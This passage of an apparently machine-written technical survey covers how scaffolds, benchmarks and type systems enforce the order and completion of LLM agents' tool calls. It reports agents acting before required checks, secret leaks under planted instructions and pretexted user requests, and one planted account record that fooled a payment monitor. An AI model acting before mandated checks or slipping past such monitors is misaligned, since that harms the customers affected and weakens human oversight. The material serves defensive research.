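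If an agent leaves a transaction open and makes no more calls, a gate that works by refusing calls has no effect. The open transaction can block other programs, since many databases lock a changed record until the transaction ends.

The rule against ending the session treats the end as another call, one that is illegal in the *active* state. If the model reports success without having committed, the scaffold returns an error that names the open transaction, and the loop continues. This turns the completion rule into an order rule, "no end before commit or rollback", and it works well when the model has merely left out the call by mistake. It doesn't help when the model has run out of tokens, because the scaffold can reject the end of the session but can't obtain another reply. Even with plenty of tokens left, a model could answer every error with "done". Kamath and colleagues' system checks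 whether the trace may end at this point, but their guarantee doesn't cover runs that end with a required call missing.

Keeping some tokens in reserve makes the problem rarer. The gate could refuse further updates once the remaining budget is only enough for a commit. But the model may spend the reserve on something else, so the final call has to come from software that doesn't need the model. In Python, a scaffold could do this as follows:

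```python
status = "error"
try:
    status = run_agent(tools, budget)
finally:
    if status != "waiting":
        tools.roll_back_open_transactions()
```

Python runs the `finally` block however the loop ends, even if `run_agent` fails with an error. The block checks `waiting` because an agent may pause to ask the user whether to go ahead, and a rollback at that point would discard the changes the question is about. The scaffold rolls back rather than commits because the agent may not have finished. In this example, a commit would save the new email address without the new phone number.

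Some systems apply a completion rule to everything an agent does. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a whole agent run as a transaction that commits only if it meets the conditions of its task and is otherwise undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's local changes in a separate copy of the files, which the scaffold discards if the task fails. The median rollback took about 4 milliseconds, so a failure mainly wastes the work the agent had done.

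The scaffold can also crash before its `finally` block runs. Database servers commonly roll back an unfinished transaction when the connection that opened it closes, which handles the crash if the scaffold held the connection. In the budget example, though, the connection may stay open after the model has stopped. With MCP, the tool server usually holds the database connection and keeps running after an agent disappears. Because MCP no longer has sessions, the server can't detect that the agent has gone by seeing a session end. It needs to roll back transactions that stay idle past a time limit. Unlike Schneider's monitors, the server can enforce a limit in seconds, because it makes the missing rollback call itself.

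### Actions that cannot be rolled back

Developers can't leave every completion rule to the scaffold and the database, because a rollback can't undo a payment. Suppose that within one transaction an agent marks an invoice as paid, sends the money through a bank's payment tool, and runs out of tokens before the commit. The automatic rollback makes the record wrong by marking the invoice as unpaid after the money has gone, and the next agent to read it may pay the invoice again.

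*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems they change. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

One remedy is compensation, which means making another call that offsets the first, such as a refund. Under Strom's standard, operations that release resources must need no further arguments and never fail. A database's `rollback` comes close to this, but a refund needs an amount and an account, and the recipient's bank may reject it. SagaLLM, a system for planning with several agents, prompts a language model to choose the compensating call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may choose wrongly. The guarantee would then depend on a model again. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating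 call.

The alternative is to hold the action back, as an edit automaton would. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls by whether they can be reversed. It carries out reversible calls immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible calls, such as emails and money transfers, until the transaction commits, and meanwhile tells the agent that they are queued. In the budget example, the payment would never leave the queue, and the rollback would be accurate.

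They tested this on an email tool with 500 transactions that failed before committing, for five different reasons, including a timeout and a failed tool call. The table shows how many of the emails went out anyway:

| Method | Emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

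All the methods also delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero once they had code written just for the email tool, so holding the call back seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer's labels.

Holding back also lets the scaffold examine the whole task before anything leaves. Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in which each call looked harmless but the combination broke a policy, for example by summarising a log that contained a password-like key and posting the summary to a chat channel. Their system stopped all 45 before any harm was done, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

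But an agent can't always continue without the result of a held call. If it must give the supplier the bank's reference number before it can finish, the payment has to go out before the commit, and any later failure can only be handled by compensation. A queue also can't guarantee that a task succeeds. Releasing none of the held calls satisfies "commit or roll back", but not a rule that a customer who has paid must receive the goods, because that rule allows only one outcome and the scaffold may be unable to achieve it.

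When two payments are held until the commit, the scaffold has to send one before the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no software above the tools can prevent this. Their system retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which payment went out and which failed. To prevent the problem, the payment services themselves would have to let a caller prepare both payments and then confirm them together.

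## How often models break rules about tool order

The practical benefit of a gate depends on how often models break the rules it enforces. These violations are easy to miss because an agent can break a rule and still get the right result.

A procedural violation is a breach of a rule about how to carry out a task, such as a call made too early or a required call left out. A task failure is a wrong result. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Four things can happen:

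| What the agent does | Result | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the charge, then refunds it | right | followed |
| Refunds it unchecked, and it happens to be a duplicate | right | violated |
| Checks the charge, then refunds the wrong amount | wrong | followed |
| Refunds it unchecked, and it was not a duplicate | wrong | violated |

A benchmark that checks only the refund gives the first two rows the same score. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) is named for cases like the second row, where an agent skips a check that the policy requires but the outcome happens to be correct. Checking the end state cannot detect violations of rules about reading data, because an agent that queries a customer's record before authenticating leaves the database unchanged.

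### Policies, simulated customers and hidden dependencies

In June 2024, Sierra, a company that develops conversational agents, released τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent works for an online shop or an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and a written policy on matters such as authorisation, fares and when to escalate a case. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the state a correct run should produce. The first release has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

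The benchmark also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. According to Sierra, early agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half the tasks, and about a quarter when they had to succeed in all eight attempts. A successor, τ²-bench (June 2025), added telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (March 2026) added voice calls, searches through company documents and corrections to existing tasks.

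In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in τ-bench runs that had passed. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all from 2025, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts. Between 27% and 78% of the passing runs contained a violation. But the judge also counted false statements about the policy and unanswered questions, so these figures don't isolate mistakes in the order of calls.

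*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports a narrower count, covering only calls that successfully changed the database in runs that passed. In the airline tasks, an agent with no added safeguards made 25.4% of these calls without first doing a read that the policy required. The share was 47.6% in the shop tasks.

The rate at which models break rules depends on which rules are counted. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 τ²-bench traces with a perfect score, but the traces came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Across all the paper's traces, 449 of 723 violations were cases of sending text and a tool call in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it has nothing to do with the order of calls.

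*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around tools that work only after another tool has changed the state, and the agent has to work out these dependencies for itself. Each task has milestones, which are conditions that must hold partway through the run or at its end, and some tasks also prohibit certain events. The score therefore depends partly on the steps the agent takes to reach the final state.

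For recent ToolSandbox results, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, went through each run call by call and recorded the first call that could not execute. The cause could be an unmet precondition, an identifier that the agent had not yet obtained, or malformed arguments. They ran GPT-5.4 on 200 scenarios in four ways:

| How the agent worked | Runs with an invalid call, of 200 | Tasks completed |
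|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 52 | 59% |
| Wrote a plan first but was free to depart from it | 35 | 61% |
| Wrote a plan and worked from it | 103 | 69% |
| Wrote a plan, had a model check it, then worked from it | 13 | 63% |

The method that completed the most tasks also produced invalid calls in the most runs. About 75 of its 138 successes came after an invalid call. In one of Rezaeian and colleagues' examples, an agent fails to remove a contact, looks up the missing identifier, and tries again. Such a mistake does little harm because the tool rejected the first attempt. The near misses in τ-bench are more serious because the tools executed them.

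The same team also ran the shop and airline tasks of τ³-bench. When GPT-5.4 worked one step at a time, it made no invalid call in 95% of runs, but none of the four methods completed more than 51% of the tasks. At least four in ten of its step-by-step runs therefore failed even though every call could execute.

*SOPBench* (2025) tests prerequisites more directly. Its tasks come with written routines and constraints, and a program checks whether the conditions for an action, such as a verified identity, were met before the agent took it. An early version had 663 cases in five domains. The original results date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

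### Scoring a trace against a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, score traces against a written procedure without using a language model as a judge. Their notation extends linear temporal logic, a standard way of making statements about the order of events. Two examples are

```
Before(authenticate, query)
G(search → F cite)
```

The first rule requires the first `authenticate` to come before the first `query`. The second rule requires every `search` to be followed eventually by a `cite`, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Other rules require a particular call to occur, or require the final answer to be grounded, meaning that every name, file path and number in it appeared in some tool result.

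`Before` doesn't check the results of calls, so it would accept a query after a refused login. AgentLTL allows custom rules, and a developer would need to write one for the customer-records service that also checks what `authenticate` returned.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is

```
C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules)
```

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers. If a task had one rule from each layer, their weights would total 14.5. A trace with all the right calls in the wrong order would violate the two order rules, which have a combined weight of 7, and score about 0.52.

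The seven models tested were Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-Next-80B, Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The tasks were twelve kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and lists to work through, and a correct run took 2 to 50 calls. The tools had meaningless names and did simple arithmetic, so a model could not guess the procedure from them. Each model did 360 runs.

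| Layer | Weight | Checks passed, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the right branch | 2 | 65–100% |
| Arguments stated in the prompt | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 | 11–69% |
| Order within pairs of calls | 3 | 14–81% |
| Number of calls to each tool | 3 | 86–98% |
| Exact arguments, including computed ones | 1 | 68–100% |

The models mostly chose the right tools and called them the right number of times, but they often got the order wrong. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on the whole sequence, but it gave the right final answer in only 43% of runs.

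These figures probably overstate the danger. The arithmetic tools keep no state, so calling them in a different order often changes nothing, and the required sequence comes from a single reference run. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often sent calls together when the procedure required them one after another. Doing the same with a bank account or a database could cause damage, but models might also do it less often there. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether their numbers apply to real tools.

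The same rules can be used to gate tool calls. In one setting, the gate refused a violating call with a warning, but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Average compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the most, from 0.60 to 0.87. A stricter gate ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower with this gate than with none, because a model can't recover from its mistakes if the run ends early.

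Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using a reward in which the compliance score counted for half. The model's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. It improved even on a kind of procedure that had no counterpart in its training.

In a test of grounding, three models had to say where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, with tools for listing and reading files. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers was grounded. It had probably memorised them, since models did worse on less popular projects. When the prompt required evidence from the files, the grounded share of its answers rose from zero to only about 4%. Most of those were refusals, which pass the grounding check because they contain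 nothing to verify.

### What existing logs leave out

Several benchmarks publish logs of past runs, so researchers can look for violations without running an agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked logs from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks assembled from calls that each look harmless alone. They used MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about order, data and elapsed time. Each of their five general rules required approval before a risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out.

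MonPoly flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, an older model. But it also flagged 29.3% of the runs without any attack. The logs contained no approvals in 6,899 AgentDojo runs and only 6 in the 483 STAC attacks. The rule "no deletion without approval" therefore in effect banned deletion, and a list of suspicious tool names would have given the same verdicts.

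Better logging alone would not fix this, because in AgentDojo the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve anything along the way. In τ-bench the customer and the agent converse, and Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gave permission before the agent changed the database.

The attack logs also lack timestamps and don't record the state before and after each call. A rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent" can't be tested on them, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test it. They propose twelve fields for every log entry: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and a label for how much to trust the source.

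Where the logs recorded enough history, more specific rules worked better. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule about payments flagged 44% of harmless runs and caught 79% of successful attacks. A rule against paying anyone who had not appeared in earlier account data flagged 24% of harmless runs and still caught 70% of successful attacks.

However, an attacker can write into that history. A single planted line, formatted like an account record, made the monitor accept 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. None of their planted lines worked after that, though an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still succeed.

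### Whether stronger models solve the problem

The most direct evidence on models from 2026 comes from Lin and colleagues. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six areas, including healthcare and finance. A program checks whether the agent had established every required fact, about the right item, before it acted. The results below are for each model in the scaffold associated with it:

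| Model | Judged a proposed action correctly | Acted before completing the checks | Left a chain of actions unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 45.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 38.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 66.9% | 33.3% |

The rates for acting too early cover only single-action tasks and exclude runs in which the model never acted. When asked only whether a given action should go ahead, the models were nearly always right. When they acted after completing the checks, they were right at least 97% of the time. Their errors came mainly from acting too early, which Claude Opus 5 did about as often as the two lighter Flash models. Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks, and the three models they tested this way still acted in about half the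 runs.

AgentLTL reports results for two models from the same family, and the larger one was much better at the task but hardly better at keeping to the prescribed order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model, answered correctly in 94% of runs and passed 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly in 56% of runs and passed 12% of the checks.

The agents in SafeActBench never saw the list of required checks and had to infer it from the task and the tools. An early action therefore isn't necessarily disobedience, and a written policy might reduce the rate of early actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how much. Its agents carried out projects whose steps had prerequisites, and each step was to happen only once unless the user ordered it redone. With Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025,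 stating the once-only rule raised the share of projects without any error from 27% to 38%. Adding an accurate checklist raised it to 55%. In one run the agent repeated a step that the checklist marked as done, because the user had mentioned it again. Letting models reason before each reply fixed such errors for a frontier model but not for the two open models in the study.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than these studies tested. The studies also use prepared tasks, so they can't show how often agents break order rules in everyday use. SafeActBench hides its requirements from every model, so its results don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 would act too early if the policy spelled out each check.

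## Checking code before it runs

A static checker can rule out a wrong order of calls before any tool runs, provided that three premises hold:

1. The text of the program exists before the program runs.
2. The program reaches the tools only through the interface that the types describe.
3. The checker knows what state each resource is in at the start.

The ten-line program that wrote a report met all of these conditions. The compiler had the program's whole text, `f` was the only way to reach the file, and line 1 created `f` in the state *unopened*. If other code had closed the file in a way the type system didn't track, the compiler's record of its state would have been wrong from then on. When a function receives a file that its caller created, the compiler needs a declaration of the file's state, such as Fugue's `[InState("connected")]` for sockets.

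An agent's tools can have three kinds of caller:

| Caller | Text exists first | Only typed access | Starting state known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code written by a developer | yes | if the developer keeps to the typed functions | yes, for resources the code creates |
| Script written by the model | yes, once the model has finished it | only if the language blocks every other route | yes, for resources the script creates |
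| Model choosing one call at a time | no | yes, since the scaffold runs every call | yes, if the scaffold keeps track |

When a model chooses one call at a time, there is no program to check in advance, so Sikaroudi enforces protocols at run time. The "yes" under typed access has an exception, because a model with a shell tool can run commands that bypass the other tools.

### The transaction protocol in Rust

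Programmers can get typestate in Rust without a special checker, because Rust's handles are affine: a function that takes a handle by value uses it up. The transaction protocol, leaving out error handling, looks like this:

```rust
pub struct Idle;
pub struct Active;

pub struct Transaction<S> {
    connection: Connection,
    state: PhantomData<S>,
}

impl Transaction<Idle> {
    pub fn new(connection: Connection) -> Self { ... }
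    pub fn begin(self) -> Transaction<Active> { ... }
}

impl Transaction<Active> {
    pub fn update(self, change: Change) -> Transaction<Active> { ... }
    pub fn commit(self) { ... }
    pub fn rollback(self) { ... }
}
```

`Transaction<Idle>` and `Transaction<Active>` are different types with different methods. `PhantomData` is a field that takes up no memory, so the state exists only for the compiler and costs nothing when the program runs. Each method takes `self`, the old handle, and returns a new one if the transaction goes on. A correct program passes the handle along:

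```rust
let t = Transaction::new(connection).begin();
let t = t.update(new_email);
let t = t.update(new_phone);
t.commit();
```

Here is what the compiler does with some incorrect programs. In all but the first, `t` starts as an active transaction.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| `Transaction::new(connection).update(new_email);` | rejected: an idle transaction has no `update` |
| `t.commit(); t.update(new_email);` | rejected: `commit` has used up `t` |
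| `t.commit(); t.rollback();` | rejected for the same reason |
| `t.update(new_email); t.commit();` | rejected: the program threw away the handle that `update` returned |
| `let t = t.update(new_email);` and nothing more | accepted, with a warning about an unused variable |

The last program breaks the completion rule, which affine handles don't enforce. A library author can partly make up for this with a destructor, which is code that Rust runs when it discards a value. The destructor would roll back any transaction the program left open.

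A call's result can determine the next state, as in Mungo. For the customer-records service, `authenticate` would return a value containing either an authenticated or an unauthenticated handle, and the program would have to examine the value to get the handle out. But if only one branch of an `if` opens a file, the branches produce handles of different types, and Rust rejects the program at the point where the branches rejoin. The 1983 version of NIL had the same rule.

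The second premise depends on who can create a handle. Because the field `connection` is private, code outside the module can't build a `Transaction<Active>` without calling `begin`, but code inside the module can. *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* suggests preventing this with a private token that only one approved function can create, though the extra code may not be worth it for a developer who trusts the module.

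The pattern also makes programs longer. For the bachelor's thesis *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications*, written with the German retailer Otto, Heuer (2026) rewrote components of production software and assessed the results with benchmarks, code metrics and interviews. Typestate clearly reduced faults and made the code easier to test, but the extra structure could make it harder to read. Heuer expects typestate to help most in code with many branches and many conditions to maintain, which includes much scaffold code.

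### Typed code around an untyped choice

Suppose a scaffold uses this Rust library to carry out calls that a model chooses. The compiler can't know which call comes next, so the scaffold has to store the handle together with a label for its current state, and examine both when a call arrives:

```rust
current = match (current, call) {
    (Stored::Idle(t),   Call::Begin)     => Stored::Active(t.begin()),
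    (Stored::Active(t), Call::Update(c)) => Stored::Active(t.update(c)),
    (Stored::Active(t), Call::Commit)    => { t.commit();   Stored::Ended }
    (Stored::Active(t), Call::Rollback)  => { t.rollback(); Stored::Ended }
    (unchanged, _)                       => { return_error(); unchanged }
};
```

The last line is a gate that works at run time. Types still help, because they check the gate's own code. If the developer added a line that passed an `update` to an idle transaction, the program wouldn't compile.

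Symbiont, a system for running agents that is written in Rust, applies typestate to the agent loop. *Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* (Wanger, 2026) describes the aim as making the policy check unskippable. In the source code of Symbi, its runtime library, the loop has four phases, each with its own type:

| Phase | Method | Next phase |
|---|---|---|
| `Reasoning` | `produce_output`: ask the model for its next actions | `PolicyCheck` |
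| `PolicyCheck` | `check_policy`: allow, refuse or modify each action | `ToolDispatching` |
| `ToolDispatching` | `dispatch_tools`: run the allowed calls | `Observing` |
| `Observing` | `observe_results`: collect the results | `Reasoning`, or the end |

Every method consumes the loop and returns it in the next phase. Only `check_policy` returns a loop in the `ToolDispatching` phase, so code that uses the library can't run tools without first calling `check_policy`. The loop also keeps the approved actions in a private field, which prevents other code from replacing them between approval and execution. Wanger includes five tests, each of which checks that the compiler rejects an illegal transition.

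Those types cover the order of the phases but not the order of the tool calls, which pass through the loop as ordinary data, each a name and a string of arguments. The loop evaluates all the calls in a reply before it runs any of them, then runs the allowed ones in parallel. The policy therefore has to enforce a rule such as "authenticate before query". The developer passes the policy to `check_policy` as a parameter, and a policy that allows everything still type-checks. The types don't determine the default behaviour either. According to Symbiont's *symbi 1.15.1*, the policy gate began refusing calls by default when it can't reach a decision only in version 1.14.0.

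Wanger also ran nine models through 874 adversarial runs. The models attempted 263 forbidden tool calls, and Symbiont refused all of them. This is evidence that the policy worked, but an ordinary run-time gate with the same policy should have refused the same calls. The benefit of the types is that a later change to the loop can't accidentally remove the gate. In the preprint, Wanger claims only this benefit, lists five assumptions behind the guarantee, and states that the design neither prevents prompt injection nor corrects a bad policy.

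Another Rust library, bob_runtime, gives the agent's turn a typestate so that a developer can pause it before a tool runs, for example to ask for approval. Its *Typestate Agent Runner* also lets the developer save the agent between steps and resume it elsewhere. The compiler cannot check a state loaded from disk, so the program has to check it at run time before the typestate's guarantees apply again.

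ToolRoute, a small TypeScript library, attaches rules about call order to the tools themselves. In its *Before / after* example, an agent has tools to search a repository, review a change and commit it. The tools' `nextAllowed` lists permit only `review` after `search`, only `commit` after `review`, and nothing after `commit`. The type checker and a run-time guard read the same lists, so both enforce the same order. If a developer writes a step that calls `commit` where only `review` is legal, the editor marks the error. If the model calls `commit` straight after `search`, the guard throws an error that names the legal next tool.

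The title of ToolRoute's *Out-of-order tool calls cannot reach your model* is misleading. The model can choose an out-of-order call at any time, and the guard keeps that call from reaching the tool. About 50 of the library's 340 lines check the model, and they do so while the agent is running.

The lists are also less expressive than the state machines for the three protocols. ToolRoute's only state is the name of the last tool called, and results don't affect it, so in the example `commit` is legal after any review, including one that found a problem.

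### Scripts that the model writes

If the model writes a script that makes several tool calls, the first premise holds again. The second becomes harder to meet, because the model may write careless code or follow instructions that an attacker planted.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system from the Swiss university EPFL for checking such scripts. The model writes short programs in Scala 3 and sends each one as the argument of an MCP tool call. A server compiles the program and runs it only if the compiler accepts it. Otherwise, the model receives the error message and can try again. The agent's own scaffold can be in any language and needs no support for the types.

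TACIT controls access with capabilities. A capability is a value that a program can't forge and must hold to do something, such as read files under one directory. Scala's experimental capture checking feature records in a value's type which capabilities it can use. A function that turns text into a number and uses no capabilities has the type `String -> Int`. If the function also writes to a log, its type is `String ->{log} Int`.

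TACIT uses this difference to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a protected directory, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The only way to work on the contents is the method `map`, which accepts a function with no capabilities:

```scala
key.map(k => k.length)                      // accepted
key.map(k => { log.write(k); k.length })    // rejected: the function uses log
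```

The first line produces a number that is also classified. If the program prints it, the user sees the number, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. The program can summarise a protected document by passing it to a second, trusted model that runs locally and returns a classified summary.

Ordinary Scala has ways around all this. A program can convert a value to a type it doesn't have, or use reflection, which lets a running program examine and call parts of itself that the types hide. TACIT therefore compiles the model's programs in *safe mode*, a subset of the language that

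- forbids unchecked type conversions, reflection, and annotations that turn checks off;
- requires capture checking, including for changes to variables;
- allows global objects and functions only if their own code is safe, or if a programmer has vouched for them.

TACIT secures the second premise with safe mode. The guarantee still depends on the compiler, the capability library, the trusted model and every module a programmer has vouched for. TACIT also checks some limits at run time. For example, the type of a file-system capability doesn't contain the directory's name, so the library checks each path and raises an error if it is outside the permitted directory.

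### What the TACIT experiments measured

Odersky and colleagues tested the protection on a software project with a directory of secrets, such as API keys. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 attacks that planted instructions in the files, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for the secrets directly in five of these and used a pretext in six, such as being an administrator with an emergency. Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them as plain text. The table gives the number of trials that leaked a secret.

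| Trials | Secrets | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (120) | classified | 0 | 0 |
| Planted instructions (120) | plain text | 0 | 3 |
| Malicious user (11) | classified | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious user (11) | plain text | 2 | 8 |

The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% with plain text, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Claude's score with plain text may be lower partly because it stopped to warn the user about an attack or ran out of time.

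On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, one attack out of 963 counted as successful with o4-mini-high, and none did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that one case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the policy allowed. This safety came with lower task completion. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks, while CaMeL, a defence that tracks data at run time, had completed 81% and 69%.

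To find out whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at their work, they ran three models on τ²-bench, ten times per task:

| Model | Airline, tool calls → Scala | Shop, tool calls → Scala | Programs that needed a retry, airline / shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | 1.58% / 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 1.43% / 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | 7.93% / 1.57% |

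All three models did slightly better with Scala. When the compiler rejected a program, the model usually fixed it in one or two attempts, and compiling took less than a second. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse with Scala, scoring 41.7% instead of 43.3%. These results remove the practical objection that models can't write an unusual, strictly typed language well enough for static checking. The reusable part of the library took about 1,000 lines, and the typed tools for each τ²-bench domain took a few hundred more.

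None of these experiments tests the order of calls. The security trials count leaks. In τ²-bench, the Scala function that cancels a reservation takes a reservation number and nothing else:

```scala
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

A program that cancels a booking before checking the customer's identity would compile. The developer could have prevented this by making the cancel function require a second argument, a capability that only a successful identity check returns. Cancelling before the check would then be a type error, as in Rust.

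### Capabilities that end with a block

TACIT limits how long a program may hold a capability. A program asks for access to a directory and supplies a block of code, which receives the capability as `fs`. When the block ends, so does the access. The compiler makes sure that no part of the result can still use it:

```scala
val text = requestFileSystem("/reports"): fs =>
  fs.access("summary.txt").read()           // accepted: the result is a string

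val later = requestFileSystem("/reports"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("summary.txt").read()     // rejected: the result still uses fs
```

In the second case, the result is a function that would read the file when called, after access had ended. The function's type would have to mention `fs`, which has no meaning outside the block.

A transaction could work the same way. A function `withTransaction` would begin a transaction, pass it to a block, and commit or roll back when the block ended. This enforces the completion rule, because the library makes the final call. (TACIT's own file functions go further and have no `open` or `close` at all. Reading or writing is a single operation, so there is no order to get wrong.)

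An agent works in turns, and in a TACIT session later programs can use the variables of earlier ones. For example, an agent can summarise a classified document in one turn and compute the length of the summary in the next. But it can't reuse the file-system capability from the first turn, because the block that provided it has returned. An agent therefore can't begin a transaction in one program, show the user the pending changes, and commit in the next program after the user agrees. It also can't use the result of one update to decide on another in the same transaction, because the model receives results only after the program has finished. Either the program has to contain a branch for every result that matters, or the agent has to gather its information first and put all the changes into a single later program.

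### Capabilities that a call can revoke

Blocks are restrictive in ordinary programs as well. *Typestate via Revocable Capabilities* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that locks a table, finds a row in it, locks the row, and then does a long calculation on the row. The program doesn't need the table once it has locked the row, but nested blocks make it keep the table locked until the inner block ends, so other programs wait unnecessarily.

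They extended the Scala 3 compiler so that a function can revoke a capability or supply a new one at any point. In their notation, the transaction protocol could be written as follows:

```scala
def begin(t: Transaction):              t.IsIdle   ?=!>? t.IsActive
def update(t: Transaction, c: Change):  t.IsActive ?=>   Unit
def commit(t: Transaction):             t.IsActive ?=!>? t.HasEnded
def rollback(t: Transaction):           t.IsActive ?=!>? t.HasEnded
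```

The arrow `?=!>?` describes a transition. The compiler looks for the capability on the left, revokes it, and supplies the one on the right. The plain arrow `?=>` requires the capability but leaves it valid. The programmer writes `begin(t)`, `update(t, new_email)`, `commit(t)` without handling the capabilities directly, whereas the Rust program had to store a new handle after every call.

To check code written in this notation, the compiler keeps a list of revoked capabilities and rejects any expression that might still reach one. Suppose the variable `c` refers to file `a` or file `b`, depending on a condition. After the program closes `a`, it can't use `a` or `c`, but it can still use `b`. If it closes `c` instead, it can't use any of the three, because the compiler doesn't know which file `c` refers to.

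The other check ties each capability to one object. `t.IsActive` and `u.IsActive` are different types, so a program can't use one transaction's capability to update another. This link also allows a completion rule, in which a library function passes a file `f` to a block and requires the block to return `f.IsClosed`. Without the link, a program could leave `f` open and return the capability of another closed file. The rule applies only where a library function requires it, because in general a program may ignore a capability instead of using it up.

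The method can check protocols that no finite-state machine can describe. In one example, a program builds a web page, and the state is the list of elements it has opened but not yet closed. This list can be any length. The compiler rejects a program that closes elements in the wrong order.

Jia and colleagues tested the compiler on examples they wrote by hand, without a language model, and left to later work a complete proof that the combined system is sound. Their work suggests how an agent might keep a transaction open between turns. A session could store the list of valid and revoked capabilities after each program and check the next program against it. The third premise might then no longer hold, because the database may have rolled back an idle transaction while the user was thinking. The session would have to query the database for the transaction's state before compiling the next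 program.

### Types that record the order of effects

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, present a programming language for agents whose effect types include the order of operations. Its main example is a workflow that reviews code. One agent proposes a change, a human approves it, and the workflow then applies it. The order rule takes one line, in which `>>` means "must come before":

```
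spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

The central judgment of the language's type system is

```
Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A
```

It means that, given the record Γ of what the variables stand for, the expression *e* produces a result of type τ, may perform the external operations in the set ε, and makes its requests in one of the orders that *A* describes. The compiler builds *A* from the parts of the program:

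| Program | Summary |
|---|---|
| requests the operation `op` | op |
| does the first part, then the second | A₁ ; A₂ |
| does one part or the other | A₁ ⊔ A₂ |

Let *a* stand for a request for approval, *w* for a request to write the change, and 1 for doing nothing. The workflow asks for approval and writes only if the answer is yes, so its summary is *a* ; (1 ⊔ *w*). The compiler translates the rule into the same notation, with * for any number of repetitions:

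```
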